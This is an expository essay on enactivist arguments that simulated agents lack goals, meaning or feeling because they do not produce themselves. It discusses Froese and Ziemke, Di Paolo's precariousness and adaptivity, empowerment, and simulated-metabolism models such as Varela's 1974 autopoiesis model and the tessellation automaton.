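# Enactivist objections to consciousness in simulated agents: self-production, precariousness and simulated metabolism

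## What enactivists mean by a living body

Enactivism is the view that cognition is the activity by which a self-maintaining being makes sense of its surroundings. The Chilean biologist Francisco Varela began the tradition, and he, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch named it in their 1991 book *The Embodied Mind*. Enactivists object to much of artificial intelligence, and virtual agents are a clear test case. A virtual agent is a program that controls a simulated body in a simulated environment. It can have sensors, limbs and surroundings that respond when it moves, but enactivists think embodiment requires more than this. In their view, a mind belongs to a body that produces itself and would fall apart if it stopped, and a virtual agent has no such body, however well it senses and acts.

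Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, raise the objection against physical robots too, so it does not depend on the body being software. They argue that a closed loop from sensors to motors and back through the world is necessary for a meaningful perspective but not sufficient. They think such systems lack a particular way of existing, which most enactivist terms are attempts to describe. Their claim is about meaning and agency, and whether a being that exists in this way also feels anything is a separate question.

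### The self-producing cell

The standard example is a single living cell. Its metabolism, the network of chemical reactions inside it, builds the membrane around it. The membrane makes the metabolism possible by keeping the reacting molecules from drifting apart. Thompson (2007) writes in *Mind in Life* that when this process stops, the components no longer form a unity and gradually diffuse back into a "molecular soup". In the early 1970s, Varela and Humberto Maturana coined the word autopoiesis, or self-production, for this circular arrangement.

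Varela's later definition, which Froese and Ziemke adopt, has two parts. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that make and break down components, and these components must

1. continuously regenerate the network that produces them, and
2. make the system a distinguishable unity in the domain in which they exist.

A bakery fails the first condition because the loaves it produces do not make ovens or bakers. The cell meets the second by producing its own membrane. The definition concerns only how a system is organized now, not its origin or purpose, so a system made in a laboratory could still qualify.

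Froese and Ziemke trace the idea that self-production matters to the mind back to Kant. Kant called a thing like a tree a natural purpose because its parts, such as leaves and roots, produce one another and exist for the sake of one another, so the relations of means and end all fall within it. The parts of a watch also exist for the sake of one another, but they did not make one another, and the watch keeps time for its owner. Enactivists adapt Kant's idea as intrinsic purpose, a goal, such as the tree's goal of keeping itself going, that arises from a system's own organization and not from a designer or observer.

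### Closure outside chemistry

By the late 1970s other writers were applying autopoiesis to social institutions, and Varela complained that they had confused it with autonomy. In *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979) he therefore offered a wider notion, organizational closure. A system is organizationally closed when its processes depend recursively on one another to be generated and realized, and together form a unity recognizable in the domain where they exist. The processes must still depend on one another in a circle, as in autopoiesis, but they need not be molecular. The definition therefore covers the nervous system and the immune system. Thompson adds the insect colony, whose boundary is social and territorial rather than a membrane. An organizationally closed system must still exchange matter and energy with its surroundings.

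Froese and Ziemke call this general property constitutive autonomy, of which autopoiesis is the chemical case. The generalization matters for artificial agents because a definition that doesn't specify a material leaves open which materials would suffice. Thompson remarks that nothing apparently rules out artificial autonomy.

Thompson grants that what counts as the system in a given case, and hence whether it is autonomous, depends on the context and on the investigator's interests. This is awkward if purposes belong to the system itself and do not depend on an observer. Thompson answers that one can always describe an organism as though something outside controlled it, and sometimes usefully, but that the description obscures patterns that arise from the organism's own dynamics. This answer may be enough, since it at least gives the choice between descriptions a basis in the organism.

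### Existing by keeping going

The philosopher Hans Jonas, a student of Heidegger, drew the same distinction in his criticism of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. Some of the field's founders had analysed purposive behaviour in terms of negative feedback. One of Jonas's examples was a target-seeking torpedo, which senses and steers. Froese and Ziemke quote his point that a feedback mechanism may be running or idle, and "in either state the machine exists". An organism cannot be idle, because "to be going is its very existence". A robot with a flat battery is still the same robot, whereas a cell whose metabolism has ceased is no longer a living cell.

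Jonas called the organism's condition "needful freedom". An organism is free in that its form does not depend on any particular collection of molecules, since matter passes through it all the time. It is needful because this flow must not stop. Jonas derived the notion of concern from this condition. He held that "we impute concern" to an entity that carries on its existence by constant regenerative activity, and that the least it can be concerned with is continuing to exist.

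A critic can accept every fact about metabolism and still decline to take the last step and speak of concern. Much of the argument depends on the premise that meaning is grounded in metabolism, but Froese and Ziemke defend it only modestly. They concede in a note that it does not follow by logical necessity, and they ask readers to judge it by how coherent it makes the theory as a whole.

Persistence is also not sufficient by itself. A tornado persists while air and water pass through it, but nobody thinks it has a point of view. Thompson (2011), in *Précis of Mind in Life*, follows the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty in treating such things as physical forms, which are stable patterns that arise under given external conditions. The simplest living forms differ because they produce their own material constituents. Jonas's contrast therefore excludes the tornado only when combined with Varela's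 definition.

In *Extended Life*, Ezequiel Di Paolo (2008), who works on robotics and cognitive science, shows that the processes that sustain a living body must also depend on that body. He starts from operational closure, which is closely related to Varela's notion. A network of processes is operationally closed if each process depends on at least one other in the network and is a condition for at least one other. This requirement alone is too easy to satisfy, as cellular automata show. A cellular automaton is an array of simple units, each of which changes state by a fixed rule according to the states of its neighbours. Patterns of activity in it can sustain themselves and, under a suitable interpretation, count as closed. But the rules that produce a pattern do not depend on it, and they keep working whatever happens to it.

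Di Paolo therefore adds precariousness. A system is precarious when its constituent processes would tend to run down or stop without the organization of the whole, even if the physical conditions were otherwise equivalent. For example, if a reaction dies away when it is removed from the cell's network but kept at the same temperature and among the same surrounding chemicals, then the network was sustaining it. In a precarious system, every process is kept from decay by others that are themselves decaying. Di Paolo says such a system "produces its own preconditions". Di Paolo also takes precariousness to be incompatible with functionalism, the view that mental states depend on causal or computational organization and not on the material that carries it.

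Di Paolo argues that life without precariousness would be no improvement, because it would be "indifferent permanence".

### Why survival is not enough

Di Paolo pointed out a gap in this account in a 2005 paper. Autopoiesis is all or nothing. A system either produces itself or has disintegrated, and the definition does not allow for a system that produces itself badly. So, as Froese and Ziemke put it, self-production yields only the crudest norm. All events that the system survives are equally good for it, and an event that destroys it leaves no system for it to be bad for.

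Living things act to improve their situation, but nothing in the definition of autopoiesis implies that a self-producing system will do so. Varela's favourite example was a bacterium in a sugar gradient, which Thompson describes in *Life and mind* (2004). The cell tumbles about until it happens on a direction in which its exposure to sugar increases, and then swims that way. More sugar is better for it than less. To account for such differences, Varela spoke of major and minor "breakdowns" in autopoiesis, but Di Paolo objects that an all-or-nothing property cannot break down a little. A system with no means of compensating for trouble would still count as autopoietic, provided that no trouble came.

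Di Paolo rejects the idea that autopoiesis comes in degrees. If it did, biologists would again have to rely on a loose list of the marks of life (growth, reproduction, responsiveness and so on), which the theory was meant to replace. Differences in cognition would also be reduced to differences in metabolism, though many things matter to an animal without directly affecting its metabolism. Di Paolo therefore keeps the strict definition and adds a second property to it.

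The new property needs the idea of a viability boundary, the limit of the states a system can be in without ceasing to exist. Adaptivity is a system's capacity, in at least some circumstances, to regulate its states and its relation to the environment so that, when it comes close enough to this boundary,

1. it distinguishes tendencies that approach the boundary from those that recede from it, and acts on them accordingly, and
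2. it thereby turns the approaching tendencies into receding ones, or brings them nearer to that, so that no future state reaches the boundary still heading outward.

Suppose a cell holds 10 units of energy, burns 1 at each time step and dies when the store reaches 0. Sugar lies two steps away, but the cell merely tolerates the decline. If its self-production works as well on 3 units as on 9, it is fully autopoietic up to step 9 and dead at step 10, without ever having changed what it was doing.

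The second cell has a mechanism that responds to a falling store once the store is down to 4 units, which happens at step 6. The cell then changes course, travels for two steps and arrives with 2 units left. From then on it takes in 3 units a step and burns 1, so it holds 4 units at step 9 and 6 at step 10, when the first cell dies. It meets the first condition because it responds to the fall as a fall, and the second because the fall becomes a rise before the store is empty. If it had only halved its consumption at step 6, it would have slowed the fall but still died at step 14.

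Now suppose a third cell has no such mechanism and happens to drift into the same sugar at the same moment. Its energy readings match the second cell's at every step, but it is not adaptive. Whether a cell is adaptive depends on why its energy store recovered, and we can't determine that from the energy readings alone.

The second cell can do this without an objective view of the world. Froese and Ziemke note that an adaptive system only has to monitor its own internal effort, meaning how much regulation a disturbance requires. Because the cell also regulates its relation to its surroundings, by changing where it goes, Di Paolo would call this regulation behaviour and the cell an agent. For the second cell, a store of 4 and falling is worse than a store of 9, and the cell acts differently in each case. Enactivists call this sense-making, which means treating events as good or bad for one's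 own continued existence.

### From life to cognition

With these terms in hand one can follow the enactivist route from life to mind. Thompson set it out in 2004 as five steps, the first of which equated life with autopoiesis. Froese and Ziemke adapt them as follows:

1. Life is constitutive autonomy together with adaptivity.
2. Constitutive autonomy entails the emergence of an identity.
3. The emergence of an adaptive identity entails the emergence of a world.
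4. The emergence of that identity and its world is sense-making.
5. Sense-making is cognition.

The "world" in the third step is the environment as it matters to the organism. Sucrose really exists in the bacterium's surroundings, but, as Thompson observes, being food is not part of the molecule's structure. Sucrose is food only in relation to a metabolism that can use it.

The first step has changed more than it may seem. Thompson's 2004 version required a boundary and a molecular reaction network. Froese and Ziemke's version does not mention molecules, so on the face of it, anyone who showed constitutive autonomy and adaptivity in some other medium would have shown life there.

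The fifth step has also drawn criticism from the philosopher Margaret Boden, who argued that it conflates cognition with adaptation and wanted to reserve the word "cognition" for something stricter. Thompson replied that adaptation is a background condition of all life, while cognition is the activity of sense-making that maintains that condition. This reply does distinguish the two, but it depends on a very thin sense of cognition as viable sensing and moving. The steps stop well short of reasoning or belief. Froese and Ziemke claim only that constitutive autonomy and adaptivity are necessary for intentional agency, and they expect the list of requirements to grow.

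The steps draw on the thesis of *Mind in Life* that life and mind share a core set of organizational properties, and that the properties distinctive of mind are an enriched version of those fundamental to life. "Where there is life there is mind," Thompson writes. Even if everything alive has a mind of some sort, it does not follow that everything with a mind is alive, which is the claim that would count against a virtual agent. The case against virtual agents therefore rests on the necessity claims that Froese and Ziemke defend, which the continuity of life and mind supports but does not establish.

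The five steps do not yet include consciousness. Some writers would include it from the start. The biologist Lynn Margulis spoke of "microbial consciousness", and Jonas could see nowhere for inwardness to begin except at the beginning of life. Thompson prefers to say that sense-making need not be conscious. Being conscious of something seems to involve being able to form intentions towards it, and there is no reason to think a bacterium has such access to its own sense-making. A felt point of view also seems to require a nervous system. And if cells were already conscious, it would be hard to relate consciousness to the unconscious processes that regulate life. In the 2011 précis, Thompson still treats the passage from a living body to a body that experiences itself as an open problem, and does not claim that *Mind in Life* solves it.

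## Why ordinary simulated agents are said to lack a point of view

In an ordinary virtual agent, such as a game character or a simulated robot, a programmer specifies the body and the controller in advance. Froese and Ziemke direct their argument at robots, but most of the adaptive agents they discuss exist only in simulation, and they make no exception for those. Their argument has four premises:

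1. A loop between sensors and motors is necessary for purposeful behaviour, but it is not sufficient for anything to matter to the system.
2. A system's goals are its own only if it produces itself under precarious conditions.
3. For events to be better or worse for the system, and not merely survivable or fatal, it must also be adaptive.
4. An ordinary virtual agent does not produce itself, and so it has no limit of its own to stay away from.

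It follows that the agent's goals are not its own and that nothing is good or bad from its point of view.

Froese and Ziemke defend the first premise with the simplest case of a loop between sensing and acting, a thermostat that senses the temperature and acts on it. The computer scientist Stan Franklin wrote that any autonomous agent, even a thermostat, has a single overriding concern, what to do next. Froese and Ziemke take this as a metaphor, because the thermostat's designer set its agenda, and they don't think a more complicated loop is different in kind. They also draw on a theory that treats perception as a skill of exploring the world by moving. Exercising a skill requires an agent who intends something, so in their view the loop presupposes an agent and cannot create one.

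For the next two premises, Froese and Ziemke discuss a robot imagined by Paul Bourgine and John Stewart, who called a system cognitive if its sensations trigger actions in a way that satisfies some "viability constraint". The robot had to keep moving around a table without falling off. Froese and Ziemke add an arbitrary rule that it must also stay on one side of the table. Under Bourgine and Stewart's definition, the robot would then stop being cognitive whenever it crossed the middle, although crossing matters only to the experimenter. This argument works well against arbitrary constraints. The edge of the table is a harder case because a fall might break the robot, so the argument needs the second premise there. The robot did not make the parts that would break, and its activity does not keep them in existence.

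### A game character that can starve

Suppose a game character starts with 100 units of food, loses one every second and gains 20 from each apple. When it has fewer than 30, it stops what it is doing and looks for apples. The game deletes it if it reaches zero. The character has a sensorimotor loop, a need for food and a limit at zero, and it usually eats before it reaches that limit. A player would naturally say that it wants to eat.

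But the programmer chose the rule that deletes the character when the variable reaches zero. If the programmer removes that rule, the variable falls past zero to minus 50 while the character walks about and picks apples as before, because its body and controller never depended on the food. A starving cell dies because the metabolism that has run out of fuel is also what rebuilds the cell, so there is no separate rule that one could remove to keep the cell going.

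The objection is that the limit could be removed while leaving everything that makes up the character intact. That a person wrote the rule is not enough on its own, since a cell made in a laboratory could still produce itself. A programmer could tie the limit more closely to the character, for instance by making the character slow down as its food runs out. Without the deletion rule, an unfed character would then come to a halt, but it would still be complete, like a robot with a flat battery. The character would meet the second premise only if its food went into making its body, which is what a simulated metabolism is meant to do.

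Froese and Ziemke consider a physical robot that comes closer, EcoBot-II, which Chris Melhuish and colleagues designed to run on fuel cells in which microbes turn raw biomass into electricity. Froese and Ziemke judge that its need for food is still imposed. But they suggest that if such a robot could gather enough food to keep its microbes alive, its foraging and its energy supply would depend on each other. The robot still would not produce itself, but the pattern of activity that joins it to its surroundings might be autonomous in their sense. They admit that nobody yet knows how to identify an autonomous system in such an abstract domain.

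This concession is awkward, because the game character's foraging also supplies what it needs to keep foraging. One difference is that the character's foraging depends on those supplies only because of the deletion rule, whereas the robot's depends on them because its motors will not turn without current. Even in the robot's case, though, any perspective would belong to the pattern of foraging, not to the machine. The argument against virtual agents therefore depends partly on which system one picks out.

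### Adding values and motivations

Robot designers had already proposed a way to give machines motives. The design principles of Rolf Pfeifer and his colleagues include a "value system", which gives the robot feedback on its actions so that it can learn. Domenico Parisi gave a robot two extra inputs that stood for hunger and thirst. Froese and Ziemke accept that such inputs help to produce the behaviour, but deny that they make the robot drink because it wants to stop being thirsty. A value system sits between the sensors and the motors and makes the relation between them more complex. If the loop did not give the robot motives before, they argue, adding a component to it will not do so.

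Froese and Ziemke take this point from Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticized early AI. Programmers had tried to tell a system which facts were relevant by adding more facts, and Dreyfus objected that these were just as meaningless as the first ones. Froese and Ziemke argue that a motivational input is also meaningless to the system, because its meaning comes from an observer. In the game, the programmer could rename the hunger variable "fuel" or "score" and the character would behave identically.

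*Horizons for the Enactive Mind* (Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher, 2007) argues that learning does not remove the difficulty either. If a designer fully specifies a system's identity, and the system cannot regenerate its own constitution, it can only follow the laws in its design, "no matter how plastic, adaptive, or life-like its performance". It may change with experience, but at some level it will meet a functional limit that it did not help set. Froese and Ziemke extend the point to artificial evolution, in which a program selects and varies the best performers over many generations. They argue that a designer must still specify, at least roughly, what sort of entity the program evaluates.

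No organism chose its constitution, and Di Paolo and colleagues don't require that. They require only that a system's limitations result partly from its own dynamics. Cells do differ from game characters in this respect, but showing that meaning depends on the difference takes a further argument.

### The robot with swapped sensors

The best test of these claims is an agent that adapts to something neither its designer nor its evolution prepared it for. Di Paolo built one in simulation, and Froese and Ziemke describe the experiment. The robot had a light sensor on each side and had to approach a light. After a while the light went out and another came on some distance away. An evolutionary algorithm selected robots for reaching the lights and for keeping the firing rate of each artificial neuron within a fixed range. Whenever a neuron's firing rate left that range, a rule changed the strength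 of its incoming connections.

Di Paolo then swapped the left and right sensors. The robots began to steer away from the light, which pushed their neurons' firing rates out of the permitted range. The connections kept changing until the rates returned to that range, and some of the robots went back to seeking light. They also recovered from other disruptions they had not faced during their evolution. Di Paolo took the idea from an old finding that people who wear goggles that distort their vision eventually adjust to them.

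Froese and Ziemke value this as a model of adaptivity but still regard the limit as imposed. A neuron firing outside its range only triggers a rule for changing connections, and the robot continues to exist. The link between stable neurons and successful behaviour is also largely arbitrary. Evolution happened to produce it in the robots that recovered, but a controller could just as well stabilize its neurons while the robot kept avoiding the light. Froese and Ziemke think better design can reduce this problem but never remove it, because the robot's organization does not generate the limit.

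One enactivist classification groups artificial systems by how they exist and how they deal with their surroundings. A type I system exists whether or not it does anything ("being by being"), while a type II system exists only through its own activity ("being by doing").

| | a: minimal interaction | b: sensorimotor loop | c: adaptive regulation of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Type I: does not produce itself** | Expert systems | Most mobile robots | Di Paolo's light-seeking robot (imposed limit) |
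| **Type II: produces itself** | Model of a cell that repairs its membrane | Model of a cell that moves towards its food | None as of 2009 |

The hungry game character is type Ic at best. More skill would not move it to the second row, because the rows differ in how a system exists, not in how well it performs. Both type II examples are models, and Froese and Ziemke leave open whether a model of a self-producing system can itself be self-producing.

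### Goals from empowerment

Perhaps an agent could have goals that no designer chose for it. Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, propose a measure called empowerment, which is the amount of influence an agent could have on what it will sense next. Formally, the empowerment of a state s is

E(s) = max I(S′; A)

where A is the agent's action and S′ is what it senses afterwards. I is their mutual information, meaning the number of bits that the later sensation carries about the action. The maximum is over all the ways of assigning probabilities to the actions.

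If the game character can move in four directions, each move in an open field leads to a different view, so its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. In a corridor, two of the moves run into walls and leave it where it was, so there are only three distinguishable outcomes and its empowerment is about 1.6 bits. Once the game has deleted the character, nothing it could do makes a difference, and its empowerment is zero. A character that maximized empowerment would therefore avoid deletion, even if it had not been programmed to treat deletion as bad.

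Guckelsberger and Salge treat zero empowerment as the agent's viability boundary, because an agent with no influence on its world cannot meet its needs. An agent that maintains its empowerment also maintains its ability to keep doing so, and they compare this circularity to self-production. They also argue that empowerment supplies adaptivity, because it falls before the agent is harmed. For example, an agent on a narrow bridge in a high wind has reason to keep away from the edge even while it is unharmed. In an earlier simulation by Guckelsberger and Daniel Polani, agents of this kind sustained themselves when energy was very scarce.

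Empowerment answers part of the complaint about value systems, because it is not defined in terms of food or any other particular good and applies to any body with sensors and motors. But Guckelsberger and Salge concede that maximizing empowerment does not by itself make an agent's existence precarious. They also assume that something has already established the boundary between the agent and its world. Those are the two things Froese and Ziemke say an ordinary agent lacks. If the programmer removes the deletion rule, the character that maximizes empowerment survives, just as the hungry one did.

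An agent can also have zero empowerment without ceasing to exist, as a switched-off robot does. Guckelsberger and Salge count this as a kind of death because the robot cannot recover unaided, but they grant that switching off most current robots does little harm. The circle they describe preserves a capacity to act, whereas the second premise requires processes that produce one another. Empowerment might give direction to a being that already produced itself, but it would not make a game character produce itself.

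### Whether organisms have purposes either

One can accept that virtual agents have no purposes and still question why bacteria should have any. Villalobos and Ward (2015) press this more radical objection in *Living Systems* by contrasting enactivism with the later work of Maturana, who shared the idea of autopoiesis but did not derive purposes from it. Maturana held that the structure of any system determines how it changes. Pressing a button on a tape recorder, for example, triggers a change, but the recorder's structure determines what that change is. In this sense a machine is as self-determining as an animal, so self-determination cannot be what gives the animal a point of view.

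Villalobos and Ward then examine two other features that enactivists rely on. The first is that an organism's sensing and moving form a closed loop. Villalobos and Ward reply that a loop, like a circle, has no beginning and does not point anywhere. An observer may say that the organism is directed at its environment, but nothing in the loop makes the environment its target. The second feature is that an organism interacts with some parts of its surroundings and not others, as the bacterium does with sugar. Villalobos and Ward reply that a candle flame reacts with oxygen and not with argon, yet nobody concludes that it values oxygen. They allow that the two features might suffice together, but ask why they would.

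Enactivists can reply that the candle flame is neither self-producing nor adaptive in the full sense, because it does not make the wax it burns and cannot detect and reverse a decline in oxygen. Villalobos and Ward deliberately do not discuss adaptivity, and they accept that the enactivist view of life may be justified in some other way. Their criticism does not prove that organisms have no purposes.

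Still, their question arises again once adaptivity is added. Froese and Ziemke hold that regulation alone gives a thermostat no purposes, and that self-production alone gives only the crudest norm. They answer that self-production creates an identity for the regulation to serve. This is intelligible, but a critic can describe the same facts by saying only that the system is organized so as to persist. If the critic is right, the virtual agent still gains no purposes, but enactivists would lose their reason for attributing a point of view to a bacterium while denying it to the agent.

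### From meaning to feeling

The argument so far has concerned goals and meaning, and Froese and Ziemke move on to consciousness almost in passing. After saying that a robot does not care what it is doing, they add, in a phrase from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, that there is nothing it is like to be one. This is a further claim, because the phrase normally means that a thing has no experience at all. They are more careful in a footnote, where they concede that tying a meaningful perspective to metabolism "does not really solve the 'hard problem'" of why experience exists.

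Thompson (2022), in *Could All Life Be Sentient?*, examines an argument an enactivist might make that all living things are sentient. By sentience he means the capacity to feel, which includes finding things pleasant or unpleasant. The argument is that living things respond to events as good or bad for them, that such responses involve attraction and repulsion, and that all living things therefore feel. Thompson objects that responding to something as good for one's survival does not entail that it feels good. An inference to the best explanation fails as well, because biologists do not seem to need feeling to explain how a bacterium finds sugar. He also points out that immune systems and insect colonies may count as autonomous, yet we do not think of them as sentient individuals.

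In *Mind in Life*, Thompson gave reasons for doubting that cells are conscious, but by 2022 he found none of them compelling. He now thinks the one about access to one's own states confuses having a feeling with knowing that one has it. He leaves open whether bacteria feel anything.

Even if sense-making can occur without feeling, the argument against feeling in virtual agents may still hold. It depends on the converse claim, that there is no feeling without sense-making, and Thompson remarks in passing that "sentience seems to be sufficient for sense-making". If that is right, and if sense-making requires self-production, an agent that does not produce itself cannot feel.

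But the two halves of this inference may use "sense-making" differently. In one sense, anything that feels pain makes sense of things, because something matters to it. Froese and Ziemke also require that events matter in relation to the system's own continued existence. A being whose pains had nothing to do with its survival would make sense of things only in the first sense. To exclude it, enactivists would have to show that all feeling derives from self-maintenance. Thompson does not try to show this in the 2022 paper. He expressly sets aside the claim that only organisms are sentient, because it would require a separate examination of artificial systems.

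How strong the objection is can therefore vary a good deal. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, grade objections to digital consciousness by three degrees of force:

- **Degree 1:** consciousness depends on something besides computational structure, but a digital system might still have it.
- **Degree 2:** a digital system would face serious practical difficulties in realizing the right structure.
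- **Degree 3:** no digital system could realize it.

The term "enactivism" covers several related objections. Some enactivists appeal to interactions with the environment that no computer can calculate, others to analog processes, and others to the complexity of living matter or to being part of a living system.

Froese and Ziemke's position, extended to consciousness, comes closest to a degree 1 objection. It counts against every ordinary virtual agent, however capable, but it does not exclude digital systems as such, because their definition of self-production does not specify a material. It would become a degree 3 objection if nothing inside a simulation could really produce itself. If simulated self-production can be real, the objection is the practical difficulty of building an agent that has it, which is degree 2.

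## What simulated metabolisms do

Since the 1970s, researchers have written programs in which simulated components produce and repair the body they make up. Such a simulated metabolism is the obvious candidate for what the hungry game character lacks. How close a model comes to supplying this depends on whether it makes its own boundary, can fail and regulates itself.

The models are deliberately simple. Autopoiesis depends on how a system is organized, not on what it is made of, so a few invented particles should be enough to illustrate it.

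### The 1974 model

Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974), in *Autopoiesis*, offered the first such model as a minimal case of autopoietic organization. Particles of three kinds, called substrate, catalyst and link, move about on a square grid under three rules:

1. **Production:** two substrate particles near a catalyst can turn into one link. The catalyst is unchanged.
2. **Bonding:** neighbouring links can join, each to at most two others, so they form chains, and a chain can close into a ring.
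3. **Decay:** a link can fall apart into two substrate particles.

Substrate can pass through a chain of links, but catalysts and other links cannot, and this is what makes a closed ring a membrane.

Suppose a single catalyst is surrounded by substrate. Links form only near the catalyst, and some of them bond into a ring that encloses it. Substrate still drifts in, and the catalyst turns it into more links, which cannot get out. When a link in the ring decays, one of these spare links can drift into the gap and bond to the loose ends. The ring holds in both the catalyst and the spare links that keep the ring closed.

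The cell therefore makes its own boundary. It can also fail, because the catalyst may drift out through a gap before a link fills it. But it does not regulate itself, since the same three rules apply whether the ring is whole or broken. It also falls short of Varela's later definition, which requires the components to regenerate the network that produces them, because the catalyst is essential but no rule produces it.

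The model also turned out not to work as published. McMullin (1997), who wanted to rebuild it, reviewed the algorithm and found significant discrepancies with the published results. McMullin and Varela (1997) then traced the problem to a fourth rule, chain-based bond inhibition, which was missing from the 1974 description. They recovered the rule from unpublished source code. It stops free links from bonding to one another near an existing chain. Without it, the spare links inside the ring form short chains and can no longer move into a gap.

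An extra rule is not an objection in itself, because any chemistry has laws that its cells did not make. But the episode shows that the three intuitive rules are not enough and that the programmers had chosen a chemistry in which the cell could last.

Later assessments of the model differ on what should count as autopoietic. Barry McMullin suggests elsewhere that a network whose members help to produce one another is not yet autopoietic, and that the network should also produce its own boundary, which should be able to separate it from other networks organized in the same way. For example, two catalysts in one sea of substrate form two cells only if each has a ring around it, because without the rings their links mix and there are no cells to count. Von Kamp (2002), in the thesis *Self-reproducing entities in an artificial chemistry*, concludes that the entities in the original model are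 not autopoietic, though those in an extended version that can reproduce are. Von Kamp also concludes that autopoiesis alone does not give a system much autonomy.

### A membrane that leaks

Bourgine and Stewart, who imagined the robot on the table, also made a mathematical model of a cell in three dimensions, the tessellation automaton. Froese and Ziemke chose it as their main example of a system that produces itself but hardly interacts with anything. It is a hollow sphere with four kinds of component:

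- **A** is the raw material. It exists outside and passes freely through the membrane.
- **B** is the repair material. Two As can combine inside the sphere to make one (A + A → B), and the inner surface of the membrane catalyses this reaction. Bs cannot pass through an intact membrane, so they accumulate up to a fixed limit.
- **C** is a piece of the membrane.
- **D** is waste. Each C eventually decays into a D (C → D), which drifts away and leaves a hole.

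If the membrane has N pieces and each decays at a rate k, it loses kN pieces per unit of time. To last, the cell must make at least that many Bs in the same time, plus any that leak out. With 200 pieces that each survive for an average of 1,000 time steps, one piece decays every five steps on average, and replacing it uses up two As.

Suppose one C decays and leaves a hole one piece wide. The Bs inside move about at random until one hits the hole, sticks there and turns into a C. The membrane is whole again, and the cell has one fewer B.

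A larger hole is more dangerous. If three adjacent pieces decay before any B arrives, a B that catches the edge can still attach and make the hole smaller, but one that goes through the middle is lost. That leaves fewer Bs for repairs, so the hole stays open longer and more of the pieces around it can decay. The missing pieces also catalysed the production of B. If the cell loses Bs faster than it can make them, each loss makes the next more likely until the sphere disintegrates.

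The cell dies differently from the game character, because no line of the program checks whether the cell is still alive and deletes it if not. A programmer could still make the cell safe by removing the rule C → D, and the sphere would then last for ever without making anything. But that rule applies to one kind of component wherever it occurs, whereas the game's deletion rule applies to the character as a whole. The cell's limit follows from how its parts are organized under the rules, even though a person wrote those rules.

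The automaton does not regulate itself. A hole does not cause the cell to do anything new, and the Bs that mend it arrive by chance. Bourgine and Stewart held that nothing in their model could properly be called "sensation" or "action", and concluded that autopoiesis is not sufficient for cognition. Froese and Ziemke still find the automaton useful as a minimal model of life. They compare it to *Buchnera aphidicola*, a bacterium with very little capacity to adapt, whose surroundings supply what it needs with almost no variation.

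Another option is to add regulation to the definition. Bourgine (2010), in *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, proposed that an autopoietic network must also regulate the boundary conditions it needs to keep existing. This might exclude the automaton, but only if "regulate" means more than repairing holes at random, so the definition still needs something like Di Paolo's account of adaptivity.

### A cell that climbs a gradient

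The 1974 cell has no way of going anywhere. Ikegami and Suzuki (2008), in *From a homeostatic to a homeodynamic self*, describe a version that moves. Froese and Ziemke explain how it works. Ikegami and Suzuki added three rules, each with an adjustable rate:

- **Insertion:** a free link next to the membrane can slot into it.
- **Removal:** a link can drop out where the membrane forms a right angle, after which it decays into substrate.
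- **Movement:** a bonded link can shift to an empty neighbouring square if this does not break the membrane.

Under these rules, the cell's outline fluctuates. When the substrate is spread evenly, the cell wanders at random. When there is more substrate on one side, the cell moves towards that side, because its membrane breaks more often on the opposite side and links from inside the cell close the breaks. The cell has no separate sensor for substrate, and no rule specifies a direction.

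Froese and Ziemke call this a minimal model of intrinsic purpose. Ikegami and Suzuki changed the conditions under which the cell forms, and the movement towards food followed. They did not program the cell to seek food, whereas someone had programmed the game character to look for apples. The same activity that builds the cell also moves it, so there is no separate controller that a designer could have given a goal. Froese and Ziemke even see a minimal form of cognition in the cell's switch from wandering to climbing a gradient when one appears.

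This reading is generous, because Villalobos and Ward's objection about the candle flame applies here too. A grass fire also advances towards dry grass. The cell, unlike the fire, builds a boundary out of what it takes in, but its climbing is no more regulated than the fire's spread. It would climb in the same way whether it was flourishing or about to fall apart.

Ikegami and Suzuki claim more for the model than Froese and Ziemke do. They compare it to cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's idea that a system can adapt by trying new settings at random whenever an essential variable leaves its safe range. In their first model, the changing shape of the membrane replaces this random search. They hold that sensors, motors and the loop between them emerge naturally from a self-maintaining cell. Froese and Ziemke accept that the cell has something like a sensorimotor loop, but not that it adjusts the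 loop to suit its needs.

In 2009 Froese and Ziemke wrote that nobody had taken this last step. They asked for a system that produces its own sensors, means of acting and an adaptive link between them, all as part of producing itself. They cite an argument by Xabier Barandiaran and Alvaro Moreno that the regulating mechanism must be partly separate from the metabolism, because it has to distinguish harmful tendencies in the processes it regulates. The bacterium *E. coli* has dedicated machinery of this sort, which links its sensors to its means of swimming, but the simulated cell does not.

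Froese and Ziemke also suggest where to start. A higher removal rate makes the simulated cell rounder, and rounder cells climb faster, but the experimenter sets the rate. If the cell's own condition could change the rate, a cell running short of links might become rounder and reach food sooner. This would be regulation in the required sense, provided that the cell's own workings, and not the experimenter, produced the connection.

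### Metabolism that steers

The next advance started with the link between metabolism and movement. Simulations of how bacteria follow chemical gradients had treated the behaviour as independent of metabolism. In such a model, a receptor responds to sugar, and the cell swims towards the sugar whether or not it can use it. In *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010), a simulated protocell instead changes how it swims according to how well its metabolism is working. It can therefore stay with whatever feeds it and leave whatever harms it, without a separate detector for each chemical.

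This comes closer to adaptivity than the gradient-climbing cell does. When the metabolism declines, the decline changes the cell's relation to its surroundings in a way that tends to reverse the decline. But Egbert and colleagues offer the model as proof that even a very simple metabolism can steer a body, which is different from building one. They supplied the means of swimming and the metabolism's effect on it, so the model does not meet the 2009 criterion.

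Steering by metabolism is not always enough to keep a cell alive. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, compared simple cells that respond only to their surroundings with ones that respond only to their metabolism, and found situations in which each kind fails to prolong its survival. This may be because a cell that only follows sugar will keep following it when it lacks something else, and a cell that only monitors its metabolism cannot react to a poison until the poison has begun to work. Egbert found that a simple switch between the two kinds of response could combine them effectively.

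Researchers still dispute whether such mechanisms amount to a cell evaluating its own condition. In *Strange (mental) machines*, a 2025 conference paper, Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands object that enactivists have not explained how a simple organism evaluates its own states. If one structural change evaluates another, something must evaluate the first, and so on without end. If the evaluation depends on some felt quality, enactivists have to say where that quality comes from. If blind mechanisms can fully account for the evaluation, it is unclear why anyone should speak of a mind.

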